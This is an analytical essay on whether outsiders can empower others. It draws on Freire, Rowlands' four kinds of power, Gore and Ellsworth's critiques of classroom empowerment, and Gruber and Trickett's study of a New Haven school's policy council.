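# Can an outside agent empower someone? The paradox of conferred empowerment

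## What the paradox says and the terms it uses

The paradox of conferred empowerment is the argument that an outsider cannot make another person powerful, because the new power comes from the outsider, the outsider can take it back, and the person ends up dependent on whoever gave it. The argument arose in adult education, community psychology and development work, where professionals try to increase other people's power. Paulo Freire, the Brazilian educator, held that nobody can receive freedom as a gift. Gruber and Trickett's *Can we empower others?* used the phrase "paradox of empowerment" in discussing how a school was governed.

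Suppose a development agency sets up a village committee, gives it money and lets its members choose between a well and a road, but keeps the right to dissolve it. Something similar happened in Afghan villages. Under the republic that ruled until 2021, a national programme set up Community Development Councils. *The Fate of Village Councils* (Bjelica, 2024) reports that the Taliban government has since abolished them and told its officials to coordinate development projects with councils of religious scholars instead. According to ACAPS's *Second update on Taliban Decrees* (2024), a single decree made both changes.

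Members of such a committee can settle questions that they could not settle as private villagers, but only while the authority above them recognizes the committee. This raises the question of whether the power was ever theirs. An agency does not strengthen the village by giving nothing, but if it gives a bigger budget, it only increases what someone above can cancel. In this report, the *giver* is the outsider (an agency, a teacher, a manager, a state) and the *recipient* is the person or group it sets out to help.

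### Two senses of "to empower"

Part of the puzzle comes from the verb "empower", which in its older sense means to authorise. WEHD, a website that reproduces an old historical dictionary, has examples of this sense from 1654 onwards. In one, letters from the Pope empower some people to found a college, and in another, Thomas Jefferson writes in 1786 of a clause that empowers a king to discontinue something at any time. Merriam-Webster's entry for *empower* still puts this sense first, with the example of a woman who empowers her attorney to act for her. This sense involves no paradox, because the client gives the attorney real legal power, and nobody considers that power less real because the client could cancel it.

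The newer sense dates from the mid-1970s. Biewener and Bacqué, in *Feminism and the Politics of Empowerment in International Development*, describe it as a process in which people develop their own capacity to act and acquire power. They trace its use in development to women's groups in South Asia that were reacting against government welfare schemes that treated women as beneficiaries. The activists held that a woman had to recognise herself as someone with rights before any programme could do much for her. The idea reached a wider public in 1985, when DAWN, a network of feminists from poorer countries, circulated a platform at a United Nations conference in Nairobi. By the mid-1990s, "empowerment" was a buzzword in the aid world. The World Bank later defined it as "enhancing" a person's or group's capacity to make choices and turn them into results, without specifying who does the enhancing.

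The grammar of "empower" did not change with its meaning. The verb still takes an object, so "the agency empowered the village" has the form of an authorisation even when it describes something the villagers must do for themselves. (English once had a reflexive use as well, now obsolete, for seizing power over others.) The paradox is partly a pun, and choosing one sense of the word and sticking to it would remove some of the trouble. But the agency would still have the right to dissolve the committee, whatever anyone means by "empower".

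AI researchers use "empowerment" in another sense, as a mathematical measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its own future. They can compute it for a robot in a maze, and it does not involve authority or self-respect.

### Four kinds of power

Disagreements about empowerment often begin as disagreements about power. In *Empowerment Examined*, a doctoral study of two women's organisations in rural Honduras, Rowlands (1995) distinguishes four kinds of power. *Power over* is control of other people. It includes making them do what they would otherwise refuse to do, keeping a subject off the agenda, and shaping what people want so that they never think of objecting. In the usual models of this kind of power, more for one person means less for another. *Power to* is the capacity to do or create something without dominating anyone. *Power with* is what a group can do together that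 its members could not do separately. *Power from within* is self-respect and respect for others as equals. Rowlands takes the last two ideas from other writers.

Power from within is on the list of powers because of what feminist writers call internalised oppression. A woman who faces violence whenever she voices an opinion may stop voicing opinions. She may eventually believe that she has none, and a seat on the village committee does little for her while she believes that.

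The village example suggests which kinds of power a giver could hand over. *Power over* is the easiest to give. The agency signs a paper, and the committee can now turn down a contractor or decide who draws water on which day. Somebody else, perhaps the agency's own engineer, loses that control, but one party can still give it to another. *Power to* can be handed over only in part. The agency can quickly transfer money, tools and permits, but the villagers have to learn to keep accounts themselves, even if the agency sends a teacher. The agency can encourage *power with* by paying for the hall and calling the meeting, but the rest depends on whether the neighbours trust one another enough to act.

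Power from within is the hardest kind to imagine as a gift. In both Honduran organisations, Rowlands found core changes that included self-confidence and a sense of being able to act. Rowlands argued that people gain these by doing things, even small things like questioning a decision, rather than by attending passively. A giver helps a good deal by treating people with respect and no longer humiliating them, but this removes an obstacle and leaves the rest to the recipient.

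The choice of definition can therefore decide the argument. The Institute of Development Studies' *Empowerment* summarises the work of the Brazilian anthropologist Cecilia Sardenberg, who contrasts "liberal" empowerment, in which individuals gain access to resources and pursue their own interests, with "liberating" empowerment, in which groups organise themselves to challenge the existing order. The liberal version covers "power to", treats power as a resource that people hold, and leaves out "power with" and "power from within". A giver can do a lot to empower people in the liberal sense, because resources can be given. Liberating empowerment requires self-organisation by definition, so a giver cannot supply it. People who disagree about whether aid empowers may both be right, because they may have different kinds of power in mind.

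The kinds of power also depend on one another. CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, describes "power within" and "power with" as the forms of agency through which people achieve their goals ("power to"). If that is correct, the parts of "power to" that a giver can supply will often go unused until the recipients supply the rest.

### Conferred and independent power

Two more terms apply to all four kinds. *Conferred power* is what a recipient can do only because a giver acts, permits or supplies something. *Independent power* is what the recipient could still do if the giver stopped helping. The committee's say over the agency's money is conferred. Afghan villages also had councils called shuras, which Bjelica notes long predated the programme's councils. Whatever a shura could settle without the programme was independent power.

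A government can still suppress a body that is independent in this sense. The shuras had never owed their existence to the aid programme, but a journalist in Kunar province reported that no body calling itself a shura was left there after the Taliban took over. Independence is also relative to a particular giver. A committee might need nothing from the agency and still depend on the state for its legal standing.

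Conferred power can turn into independent power. A treasurer has conferred power if she can balance the books only while the agency's trainer sits beside her, and independent power once she can balance them alone. Any version of the paradox that ignores this possibility would wrongly imply that teaching is impossible.

Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall (2018), in *Organising Concepts of ‘Women’s Empowerment’ for Measurement*, draw a related distinction between direct and indirect freedom. A person has direct freedom when she brings about her own outcomes and indirect freedom when others make decisions on her behalf. They give the example of a newly married couple in Nepal. The wife wants to finish university and find a job but worries about having time for a child, and her husband proposes that she give up her studies and stay at home. One observer sees a woman whose husband will control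 her future income, while another sees a woman relieved of an exhausting double load. Gram and colleagues list the worries that indirect freedom encourages dependency and pushes women's voices aside, and that direct freedom places too much weight on self-reliance and reflects a masculine ideal. They argue that, because most support brings some dependency, averaging the two freedoms into one score gives a result that is hard to interpret.

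It is also better to report conferred and independent power separately. This distinction differs from the one concerning direct freedom, because a committee that takes every decision itself has direct freedom even though its budget is conferred. Conferred power can also be worth wanting. A village with no road might sensibly prefer a great deal of conferred power to very little of its own.

### Three claims in one argument

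The paradox combines a conceptual claim, a claim about the relationship between giver and recipient, and a causal claim, though it is usually presented as one argument. The first, the *self-generation claim*, is that empowerment consists in the recipient's own activity, so nobody can hand it over. O'Neil, Domingo and Valters write in *Progress on women's empowerment* that empowerment is not something anyone can do to or for women. The second, the *revocability claim*, is that the giver can withdraw conferred power at their discretion. The third, the *dependence claim*, is that receiving power reduces the recipient's independent power or the motive to build it.

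Writers often conflate the self-generation claim with an accusation against givers. An article by Rowlands, reprinted in Oxfam's *Development and Social Diversity* (1996), cites the educationist Taliaferro for the view that true power comes from within, and that talk of one group giving it to another hides an attempt to keep control. A giver who sincerely wanted to let go of control would answer the accusation but not the self-generation claim.

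Small changes to the village example show that the claims are distinct. Suppose the agency hands over the money with no right to reclaim it, then goes home. The villagers farm, meet and settle disputes as they always did, so they have lost no ability. But the agency's engineer picked the site of the well, and the committee's only act was to sign. Someone who accepts the self-generation claim will say that the village got a well but no empowerment, even though nobody can take the well away and nobody has become more helpless.

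No survey could refute that judgement, because it concerns what empowerment is. A clear case of someone gaining the relevant kind of power with no activity of their own would count against it. A woman who never campaigned for the vote but receives it through a change in the law looks like such a case. A defender can reply that she has been empowered in the older sense of being given authority, and will be empowered in the newer sense only when she uses it. The reply is fair, but relying on it too often makes the claim true by definition and uninformative to an agency. The self-generation claim is most convincing about "power from within" and least convincing about "power over". It also leaves outsiders plenty to do. The same article in the Oxfam volume calls empowerment "a process that cannot be imposed by outsiders" but adds that suitable outside support can speed it up.

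Suppose the self-generation claim is wrong, and a committee with money and authority counts as empowered no matter who arranged it. The agency can close the committee with a letter. But the members are learning to keep accounts and bargain with contractors, and even if the agency closed the committee tomorrow, they could do more on their own than before it arrived. So the revocability claim is true of their budget, but the dependence claim is false.

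The revocability claim fails as a general statement about gifts of power, because transfers that the giver cannot undo are common. An agency cannot take back literacy, and it may have no legal way to recover land once it has signed over the title. Even conferred power need not be at anyone's discretion, since a court or a contract may oblige the giver to keep supplying it. The claim is often correct about a particular arrangement, though, and one can check it by reading the terms and finding out who controls the account. Discretion over conferred power also passes to whoever takes over the giver's position. The government that dissolved the Afghan councils, for example, was not the one that had set them up. The original giver's good intentions therefore protect the recipient only while that giver stays in place.

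The dependence claim can be true by itself. Suppose the agency endows a permanent fund under independent trustees and hires a manager to run the village's works. As before, the committee's authority over the fund counts as real power. Nobody can take the money back. But the villagers stop meeting because the manager takes care of the works, and the young never learn how their parents shared out the job of clearing the irrigation channels. If inflation then erodes the fund, the village copes worse than it did before anyone helped it.

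This is a prediction about what help does to people, and evidence could contradict it. Researchers could compare what the villagers can do without help before and after the programme, preferably alongside similar villages that had no programme. If the villagers' independent power held steady or rose, that would count against the prediction. A committee that runs well while the agency is still paying does not settle the question.

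Rowlands's two Honduran cases show how hard it is to interpret such comparisons. An outside agency started a two-year course for village health promoters in Urraco, and its co-ordinating team's role in the study groups unintentionally fostered a sense of dependence. A local peasant woman started the other organisation, PAEM, whose groups chose their own leaders and whose members later took up a grain warehouse project. This fits the dependence claim. But the organisations also differed in what they taught and how much they asked women to examine their own lives, so the outside origin may not explain the different outcomes. PAEM also had a problem with reliance on a few key individuals. The women in Urraco gained confidence and learned to run medicine chests and infant weighing sessions, which they might well have kept up without the team.

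## Freire's case that freedom cannot be a gift

The self-generation claim, that nobody can give empowerment to someone else, owes much of its influence to Paulo Freire, who was imprisoned for teaching Brazilian peasants to read and then spent years in exile. In *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* (1970), Freire wrote more about landowners and peasants than about aid workers and villages, but he addressed his argument to anyone trying to free other people, including revolutionaries on his own side.

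Freire calls a situation oppressive if one person exploits another or stops that person from acting as a responsible human being. On this view, oppressed people not only lose income but also become instruments of other people's plans. To be free, they would have to make their own plans and take responsibility for them.

### The argument of the first chapter

Freire starts with the charity that people who profit from an unjust order often give to those it keeps poor. He calls this false generosity because it can continue only while the injustice keeps producing people in need. A landowner, for example, can help landless labourers every winter only while there are labourers without land. Freire adds that such givers become desperate when anything threatens the source of their generosity. A truly generous person, he argues, would work towards a world in which fewer people needed charity.

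This part of the argument applies only to givers who benefit from the injustice. A visiting nurse who would be delighted to see malaria disappear is not falsely generous. Freire's next argument applies to her too. He calls it "prescription" when one person imposes a choice on another and so brings the other's thinking into line with their own. Even if the choice is a good one, the recipient has carried out somebody else's decision, and Freire thinks that people who live this way for long enough begin to judge themselves by their superiors' standards. He describes peasants in educational projects who would begin a lively discussion, then break off and apologise to the educator for talking, saying he was the one who knew things.

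People who have absorbed this outlook tend to imagine success as taking the boss's place. Freire's example is the peasant whom a landowner promotes to overseer. He says such a man nearly always becomes more of a tyrant to his former comrades than the owner was. The promotion gives the overseer *power over* other people without changing how the estate works, and all of that power is conferred, because the owner can send him back to the fields at any time.

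Freire offers the overseer as proof that the oppressed take the oppressor as their model of manhood. Yet he also remarks that the overseer must be at least as tough as the owner to keep his job, which could explain the harshness without any theory about the man's mind. Someone who had never admired the owner might behave just as harshly under the same threat of dismissal. If so, the remedy is to change who can dismiss the overseer, and reflection cannot substitute for that change. Freire gives no figures for how many overseers become tyrants.

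The same outlook makes people afraid of freedom. To be free, they would have to give up the guidelines they have lived by, take responsibility, and risk reprisals against themselves and their neighbours. A sociologist told Freire about armed peasants who had seized a large estate and planned to hold the landowner hostage, but none of them had the courage to guard him.

Freire concludes that people have to change themselves and their situation together. Labourers who only come to understand why they are poor leave the estate as it was, while a transfer of land alone may give them a new boss from among their own number. He calls doing both *praxis*, which means reflecting and acting on the world to transform it. A group looks for the causes of its trouble, picks one it can address, acts, and examines the result before acting again. In this context, Freire says that people acquire freedom "by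 conquest, not by gift". A gift of land or rights would change the situation but not the recipients.

### Banking and problem-posing education

In the second chapter Freire applies the argument to teaching. In what he calls the "banking" concept of education, the teacher deposits information and the students store it. They can recite that the capital of Pará is Belém without knowing what Belém means for Pará, or Pará for Brazil. Adults learning to read are taught trivial facts, such as that Roger gave green grass to the rabbit rather than the goat. The teacher chooses the material without consulting the students, and they adapt to it.

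Freire's complaint applies even when the material is true. He thinks that the more students work at storing deposits, the less they develop the critical awareness that would let them change anything. This is a version of the dependence claim, and he asserts it without comparing groups of students. A few pages later he weakens it by saying that the deposits contain contradictions about reality, and that students who notice these may turn against the people who made them passive. Students can also use what they were taught for their own purposes, as when a labourer who learned to read from the sentence about Roger reads his lease.

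The alternative is problem-posing education, in which the teacher poses a problem from the students' own lives and investigates it with them. In a village without a road, an educator might ask who decides where roads go. She would need the villagers' answers as much as they needed hers, because they know things about the district that she does not. Freire expects teacher and students to learn from each other. His harshest criticism in the chapter is of revolutionaries who hope to liberate people with slogans and propaganda. He insists that people cannot be liberated this way, because the revolutionaries are still making deposits.

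### Neither a gift nor a self-achievement

Freire saw a role for outsiders in liberation, although the line about conquest, read alone, suggests that people must free themselves without help. In the book's table of contents, the summary of the first chapter ends with the words "liberation: not a gift, not a self-achievement, but a mutual process". In the chapter itself, Freire says that even the best-intentioned leaders cannot bestow independence and, close by, that no one becomes free by their own efforts alone.

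Freire was still saying this years later in *A Pedagogy for Liberation*, his book of conversations with the American teacher Ira Shor, often dated 1987. *Rethinking Empowerment* (Archibald and Wilson, 2011) quotes an exchange in which Shor asks whether a physics course taught through dialogue empowers the students. Freire agrees that it does but finds it curious that people in the United States are so preoccupied with the word. In the same conversation, he says he does not believe in self-liberation, because liberation is a social act. In his view, someone who feels free but does nothing to help others become free has only an individualist notion of freedom.

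That is a much stronger claim than the one about outside help. Suppose a woman learns bookkeeping from an agency's trainer and leaves the village for a better job in town. Most people would, with good reason, call her empowered because she can do more than before, but Freire would not call her liberated, because she has changed nothing for her neighbours. Liberation is a narrower idea than empowerment, so his argument that nobody can give people liberation does not settle whether anybody can empower them.

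Later writers in Freire's tradition kept both halves of his position. *Conscientizaçao* (2014), an article on his idea of critical consciousness, notes that he did not expect it to arise automatically and thought it required interaction between teachers and learners. Sardenberg, in *Liberal vs Liberating Empowerment*, finds that most feminists agreed that a third party cannot bestow empowerment but can facilitate it. She also quotes Srilatha Batliwala, an Indian writer on women's empowerment who drew on Freire and went further. Batliwala held that external forces must induce or stimulate the process, because people living in subjection do not necessarily start demanding their rights spontaneously.

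The outside educator can therefore still bring people together, put questions to them, supply facts they lack and argue with them. She also keeps her authority. *Making Freire's First 'Talking Book'* (Shor, 2017) reprints part of a conversation in which Freire denies that a democratic teacher should have less and less of it. He says the teacher must never turn authority into authoritarianism, but adds, laughing at the paradox, that "Freedom needs authority to be free". He also warns that education is not the lever that transforms society, and that teachers who limit their struggle to the classroom risk despair. He expects them to join with others outside it.

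The educator cannot supply the conviction that things must change. Freire says that the leaders of a revolution reached this conviction for themselves, by acting and reflecting, and that everyone else has to reach it in the same way. He criticises people from the privileged classes who join the cause. They sincerely want to change the unjust order, he says, but they believe that they must be the ones to change it, and they talk about the people without trusting them. One sign of this distrust is alarm at each step the people take and each doubt they express. An agency official who worries whenever the village committee departs from the plan fits this description.

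### Older versions and their different reasons

Others had argued that liberators cannot confer freedom, though not always for Freire's reasons. John Stuart Mill, in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), opposed sending armies to free a foreign people from its own rulers. People who will not face labour and danger for their liberty, he thought, will not keep it for long after outsiders have given it to them. He made an exception where a second foreign power was propping up the tyrant, since even a people devoted to freedom might lose against such odds. (He also exempted peoples whom he called barbarous, and so left it to the civilised to judge who was fit to struggle.)

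Five years later Karl Marx opened his draft rules for the First International, a federation of workers' organisations, by stating that the working classes must conquer their own emancipation. Marx and Friedrich Engels later invoked the principle against middle-class philanthropists who considered workers too uneducated to free themselves. Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist from Martinique, gave a further reason in *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952). He described slaves whose masters had freed them without a fight. Their way of life changed, but in Fanon's view they had never made the masters recognise them as equals, because the masters alone had decided to free them.

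Mill made a prediction that historians could test by finding out how long imposed liberties have lasted. Marx's rule is largely advice about whom to trust. Fanon's point would stand even if the freed slaves and their descendants kept their liberty forever. Freire draws on all three ideas, which is one reason it is hard to say exactly what evidence would count against him.

### Is the struggle itself a form of power?

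Freire sometimes writes as if struggle were already a form of freedom. He says that people cannot enter the struggle as objects to become human beings later, and that the struggle to be more fully human has begun once they are seriously trying to change their situation. Elsewhere, struggle looks more like a cause of freedom, as when he says that the oppressed begin to believe in themselves only when they get involved in organised action.

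Suppose the labourers on an estate organise, strike for two years and lose. They have learned to run meetings and manage a strike fund, and they are much less frightened of the owner. But they have no land, and every owner in the district now refuses to hire them. Freire cannot dismiss their defeat by saying that power consists only in struggle, because he demands a change that anyone could verify and calls it a farce to declare that people should be free while doing nothing tangible about it.

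If they win, their grandchildren will grow up with land and a vote that they never fought for. Most free people today are in the same position. Freire says that people must pursue freedom constantly, and that after a revolution his pedagogy becomes a permanent process for everyone, so the grandchildren must work to keep what they have. But keeping land and a vote that someone else gave them is not conquest.

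The causal version holds up better against these cases. People who have fought for something may well end up with more skill and confidence than people who were given it. Freire's best evidence on this point is a speech by a peasant leader in Chile, who said that the bosses used to call peasants lazy drunkards, but that now that they were respected as men, they would show everyone that they never had been. Freire cites this to show how quickly self-contempt fades once the situation of oppression begins to change. But the man was speaking at a meeting of an *asentamiento*, a production unit of the Chilean agrarian reform, which peasants had pressed for but a government enacted. The speech is therefore evidence that a change the recipients did not carry out alone can restore their confidence, at least where they are active in what comes next. Finding out how much the recipients' own effort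 adds would require comparing groups that differ in it, as some trials of community programmes have tried to do.

A small part of the stronger claim is true by definition, since a decision someone else makes for the villagers is not their own. This applies to the act of choosing and perhaps to the self-respect that goes with it, but a giver can still supply many of the options they choose from.

### Who decides that someone's consciousness is false?

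Freire's diagnosis allows him to discount what people say about themselves. In his view, a peasant who thinks nothing can be done is fatalistic, and one who defers to the teacher has internalised a low opinion of himself. He also says that many peasants want land reform to become landowners and bosses over other workers, rather than to be free. He discounts the protests of former oppressors too, saying that they sincerely believe the new order oppresses them, but only because any loss of privilege feels like oppression to someone who has had it. These judgements may all be correct, but if neither side's testimony is reliable, a great deal depends on who decides which statements are true.

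In one of Freire's examples, a peasant in a discussion group asked the educator to explain the pictures first, since that would take less time and "won't give us a headache". Freire takes this to show that the man does not realise how much he already knows, but it could equally be a reasonable request from someone tired after a day's work. Similarly, a peasant's wish for a farm of his own may not come from the oppressor. An educator who overrules that wish on the ground that it does comes very close to what Freire calls prescription.

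Freire saw some of this risk. He requires the educator to trust people's ability to reason, rules out propaganda even in a good cause, and tells those who commit themselves to the people to re-examine themselves constantly. These rules limit an educator's methods, but they do little to stop the educator from deciding the conclusion in advance. Freire says that true reflection leads to action, so a group that reflects and decides to leave things alone has apparently not truly reflected. Batliwala, as Sardenberg quotes her, says that women "must be convinced" of their innate right to equality. The belief is a good one, but she has decided what they will conclude before the discussion starts.

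The example of the peasants with the hostage suggests that an educator has a much stronger case for speaking of internalised oppression when it frustrates what people are trying to do than when it explains why they disagree with her. The peasants had made a plan and wanted to carry it out, but fear stopped them. Anyone who said that the landowner still had a hold on their minds could appeal to the peasants' own aims, and the peasants could confirm it. A man who wants a private farm, and is content once he has one, shows no such sign of being divided against himself. The rule is imperfect, because someone thoroughly crushed may have no plans left to frustrate. The educator can help that person see more possibilities, but then has to accept the person's answer, even if she dislikes it.

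### Gore on the word "empower"

By the late 1980s, many university teachers in the English-speaking world were describing their work as empowering students. Jennifer Gore, a teacher educator who shared their politics, thought the verb was misleading them. In *What Can We Do for You!*, Gore (1990) argues that "empower" tends to carry three assumptions: that some agent does the empowering, that power is a kind of property, and that everyone knows what the empowered person will look like at the end.

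The agent of empowerment is nearly always the teacher. Gore quotes a feminist writer, Margo Culley, who credits the teacher with the power to replace students' self-hatred with self-love and blindness with knowledge. Gore objects that this view attributes extraordinary abilities to teachers, whose institutions constrain them, and divides the world into those who empower and those who need empowering. She says teachers who consider themselves already empowered can easily become arrogant and stop examining their own part in the conditions they want to change.

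Freire anticipated much of this. He denied that anyone liberates anyone else, and he demanded that teachers let their students teach them. Most of Gore's examples come from later American writers, especially Henry Giroux and Peter McLaren, and she places Freire and Shor in a separate strand that pays more attention to particular classrooms. But Freire's educator still takes the first step. She arrives with a view of how oppression works and a method for discussing it, so she is an agent in her students' empowerment even if she does not claim credit for it.

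Gore rejects the idea of power as property, following the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that people exercise power rather than possess it and that it exists only in action. If so, a teacher has no power to hand over. Gore proposes to redefine empowerment as exercising power to try to help others exercise theirs, which may not succeed. Freire could accept this definition, since it agrees with his attack on education as a transfer of deposits. It also helps with a dilemma that Gore found in the work of the philosopher Kathryn Pauly Morgan. Morgan feared that a feminist teacher who uses her authority destroys democracy in the classroom, while one who gives it up no longer shows students a woman in authority. The dilemma is much less serious if a teacher can use her authority to help students do more, as Freire thought she could.

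But Gore's view goes too far if it implies that nobody can transfer power. If an agency gives a village committee the right to reject a contractor, contractors will take more care even if the committee never uses that right. Freire also seems to need power to be something people can hold, because he wants the oppressed to take away the oppressors' power to dominate.

The remaining assumption is that empowerment has an end state. Gore cites Elizabeth Ellsworth on the goals that writers in this field had set themselves, such as "human betterment" and transformative social action, and asks what a teacher is supposed to do with them on an ordinary school day. A Freirean can answer that there is no end state, because Freire describes human beings as always unfinished. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paulo Freire (1921—1997)* reports that some readers find a fixed idea of human nature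 in his work, while others, who stress his debt to Hegel, think that the process of becoming is what matters to him. The second reading removes the end state but keeps a direction, since some changes make people more fully human and others less so, and somebody still has to say which are which.

Gore tested the vocabulary on her own work. She had encouraged trainee teachers to question the school system and consider collective political action, hoping to empower them as they entered their profession. Some decided they could not bear to teach in such an oppressive system and never started, and some taught briefly and left. Others found no colleagues to act with, went ahead alone, and were ostracised in their schools and risked losing their jobs. Still others accepted things as they were. Gore gives no numbers and had no comparison group, so we cannot tell how these trainees would have fared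 with a less political teacher. A Freirean would say that she had offered reflection without organised action, which Freire himself warned against. This is probably right about the trainees who ended up alone, although a teacher educator cannot follow every graduate into a school and build a movement there.

### Ellsworth's classroom

*Why Doesn't This Feel Empowering?* (1989) describes one course that Ellsworth taught at Madison in 1988, after racist incidents on the campus, to students who differed in race, sex, nationality and class. The literature on critical pedagogy recommended sharing authority, encouraging students to find their voices and relying on open dialogue. Ellsworth reported that when the class tried this, it made some of the problems worse, including the racism they had met to oppose. Some students risked more than others by speaking. Some women found it hard to put race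 first if that meant keeping quiet about sexism, and Ellsworth, who was white, could not claim to understand racism better than the students who had lived with it.

Archibald and Wilson summarise Ellsworth's criticism of three ways in which teachers had hoped to share power. In the first, teacher and students examine their views together, which she thought put too much faith in rational argument. In the second, the teacher relearns the subject alongside the students. She saw this as still a plan for raising students to the teacher's level of understanding, on the unexamined assumption that the teacher's was better. In the third, teachers admit that teaching is always directive and judge each use of authority by what it empowers people to do. She thought the accounts of what people would be empowered to do were too abstract to challenge any actual institution or group.

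Freire had a reply to the first part of this. In a passage that Donaldo Macedo quotes in his introduction to the anniversary edition of *Pedagogy of the Oppressed*, Freire says that dialogue is a way of knowing and that teachers should never use it as a mere tactic for involving students. Macedo complains there that some educators have turned it into something like group therapy. A Freirean could add that people in a real dialogue don't only exchange experiences but also study something outside themselves, such as how a university handles complaints of racism. Freire also expected relearning to go both ways, since he thought peasants knew things their teachers did not.

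The harder problem is that Freire's discussion groups brought together people who shared a situation, with no landowner present, while Ellsworth's students were on different sides of several kinds of inequality at once. Ellsworth herself was on the advantaged side of some of them. In his later work with Macedo, Freire accepted that race, class and gender all shape oppression and that no single one explains the rest, but this does not tell a teacher how to run a discussion among people who have reason to be wary of one another. Ellsworth's students partly solved this by forming smaller groups with others who shared their position, meeting outside class, and returning to work with the rest as a coalition. Freire would have recognised these groups, which the students organised themselves and which were not part of Ellsworth's plan for open dialogue among everyone.

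## What the giver keeps: day-to-day control and the option to withdraw

Almost twenty years before Ellsworth's single course, the teachers of a whole school in New Haven, Connecticut, tried to share their authority. A researcher sat in on the meetings and wrote down what people said. The school was High School in the Community, an inner-city public school that opened in 1970. Gruber and Trickett had it in mind when they wrote of a paradox of empowerment in 1987.

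The school had no principal. Its teachers, who had founded it, tried to make decisions by consensus instead of voting. Some of them grew uneasy that parents and students had no vote, and in January 1971 they set up a policy council of five parents, five students and five teachers, each with one vote. They also had practical motives, since the school needed parents' support against attacks from outsiders, and involving parents in decisions helped it meet the guidelines for federal money. The council's bylaws gave it authority over the budget, hiring and firing, discipline, attendance, the curriculum, admissions and the use of the building. Parents and students held ten of the fifteen votes, so on paper they could outvote the teachers on any of these matters.

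Gruber took verbatim notes at every council meeting in the school's first four years, 1970 to 1974. Each year the researchers also interviewed every council member and all of the school's 20 to 23 teachers, and in 1983–84 Trickett asked teachers what had happened to the council since. For part of the period the school had two units, each with its own council, but the paper treats them as one because they worked in much the same way. Gruber and Trickett define empowerment as the decision-making power people actually have in an organisation, as distinct from how empowered they feel.

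### Equal votes in New Haven

Teachers held a third of the council's seats but raised well over two-thirds of the issues. When the council discussed what to look for in a new English teacher, a teacher reported the staff's view and asked for other views. The parents mostly asked what the staff thought. The students kept quiet until a teacher prodded them, and then only one answered.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion as the count of who raised issues. The count alone doesn't show who won, since a council can vote down whatever teachers propose. In spring 1971 the teachers asked the council to approve an attendance policy that they were already applying, and in early 1973 they reorganised the school's administration without telling the council. By spring 1972 many members thought that most of what they discussed was trivial. Over a third of the meetings in the school years 1972–73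 and 1973–74 lacked a quorum, and in 1973–74 the council did not meet until February. In later years it was either dormant or worked like an ordinary parent-teacher association, although nobody had abolished it or taken away anyone's vote.

Gruber and Trickett attribute this mainly to what members brought to the council. Teachers spent all day in the school and dealt with the district's administrators, while parents learned most of what they knew from their children. For example, the council had authority to allocate the school's money, but parents and students felt they knew too little to draw up a budget, so they mostly just reviewed the one the teachers wrote. "If the staff doesn't bring up problems, we don't know they exist," one parent said.

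Parents resented their lack of information but accepted their lack of expertise as natural. They pressed for hiring committees that gave teachers more weight, and one year they opted out of hiring altogether. The adults doubted the students' judgement and often told them so in open meetings.

Teachers also had to carry out most of what the council decided. When a parent suggested in 1972 that the school move from quarters to trimesters, a teacher objected that it was dangerous for the council to consider this before the people who would have to implement it had done so. The council took no action. According to Gruber and Trickett, teachers rarely used this argument as a weapon, but they seldom needed to. Teachers held all of these advantages, so none offset another, and the gap widened as the school grew and its staff specialised. Teachers could hand over votes like property, but much of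 their power lay in what they did every day, as Gore would have expected.

The school's dislike of hierarchy made things worse. At an early meeting a student opposed having a permanent chairman, arguing that the post would go to a parent or a teacher, who would then have too much power. The student was probably right about who would get it. But the chair changed hands often and carried little responsibility, so complaints were lost, members passed resolutions that no one followed up, and teachers often failed to deliver reports they had promised. Gruber and Trickett call this the "tyranny of structurelessness", a phrase from the feminist writer Jo Freeman, who had observed that groups which refuse to have formal leaders get informal ones, whom members find harder to challenge. The council also had no staff and no budget. Teachers could talk to one another daily, while parents and students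 had no means of organising the people they were supposed to represent.

### When the council did act independently

The council sometimes acted independently. In its first year it voted against admitting ninth graders, although most teachers wanted them. Another year it insisted on interviewing applicants for teaching jobs and rejected every candidate for one post. After the school lost several days to a teachers' strike in 1973, the staff proposed a new timetable, and the council rewrote much of it because its student members could predict how other students would react.

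The strike case fits Gruber and Trickett's explanation well, because for once the students knew something the teachers did not. So does the vote on ninth graders, since nobody yet knew much about a school that had just opened. The hiring case fits less well, because parents felt least qualified to make decisions about hiring. Some teachers backed the parents and students against the other teachers, which may matter. If so, a divided staff can give a weak council an opportunity that better information would not.

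### The loop from a partial grant to a weak council

Gruber and Trickett draw a general argument from this. A favoured group can empower others because of its position in an institution, but it keeps that position, so the power it grants is only partial. This leaves the new body ineffective, which discourages the favoured group from granting more. Members also lose interest because they gain little from attending meetings where little is decided, and their absence weakens the council further.

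Interviews with the teachers show part of this happening. By spring 1974, one teacher said that parents could not be trusted without seeing things for themselves, and another said that parents were not in the school enough to run it. Barely two years earlier, one of the teachers who now doubted the parents had complained that the school was failing to share authority with the council.

Gruber and Trickett also report that teachers grew wary when the council looked capable of changing the school, which the loop leaves out. Teachers resisted giving it a say over individual courses, and one warned that it might reject innovative ideas. They therefore had reason to hold back whether the council was weak and seemed a waste of time, or strong and might damage what they had built. Giving the council a secretary and a budget would have dealt with the first worry but could easily have made the second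 worse.

A council with authority over only a few issues can still be effective on those issues. To make a council effective, Gruber and Trickett suggest bringing it issues on which parents or students know something the teachers don't, and arranging the school so that some decisions require the council's vote. They also think an egalitarian body needs strong leadership at the start to keep existing inequalities from taking over. But they acknowledge that the leader may be unwilling to step back later, or that the followers may have got used to following.

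One school is enough to refute the idea that equal votes guarantee equal power, but not to show how often such councils fail. Nor can the researchers tell which cause made this one fail, because the council lacked information, a chair and a budget all at once, and they had no second school that lacked only one of these. Gruber and Trickett argue that the case is especially telling because the conditions were good: the school was small and new, and insiders had started the experiment. They also cite similar disappointments in political parties, city neighbourhoods and factories. But a new school makes enormous demands on its teachers, so it may be a poor setting for a council that needs their spare time.

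Some of the people involved might not call the result a failure. Some parents said they wanted to feel comfortable with the school and did not need to control it. The school increased parents' and students' belief that they could influence things they disliked, and students had real choice over their courses. The council largely failed by Gruber and Trickett's definition of empowerment, but a researcher who defined empowerment as having options, or as a sense of control, could have judged the same four years more favorably.

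### The kindly master

The New Haven teachers never had to take anything back, because they kept control of the school's daily work. Another giver might hand over every daily decision and keep only the right to cancel the arrangement. If that giver is generous and never uses the right, the recipient does not obviously lack anything.

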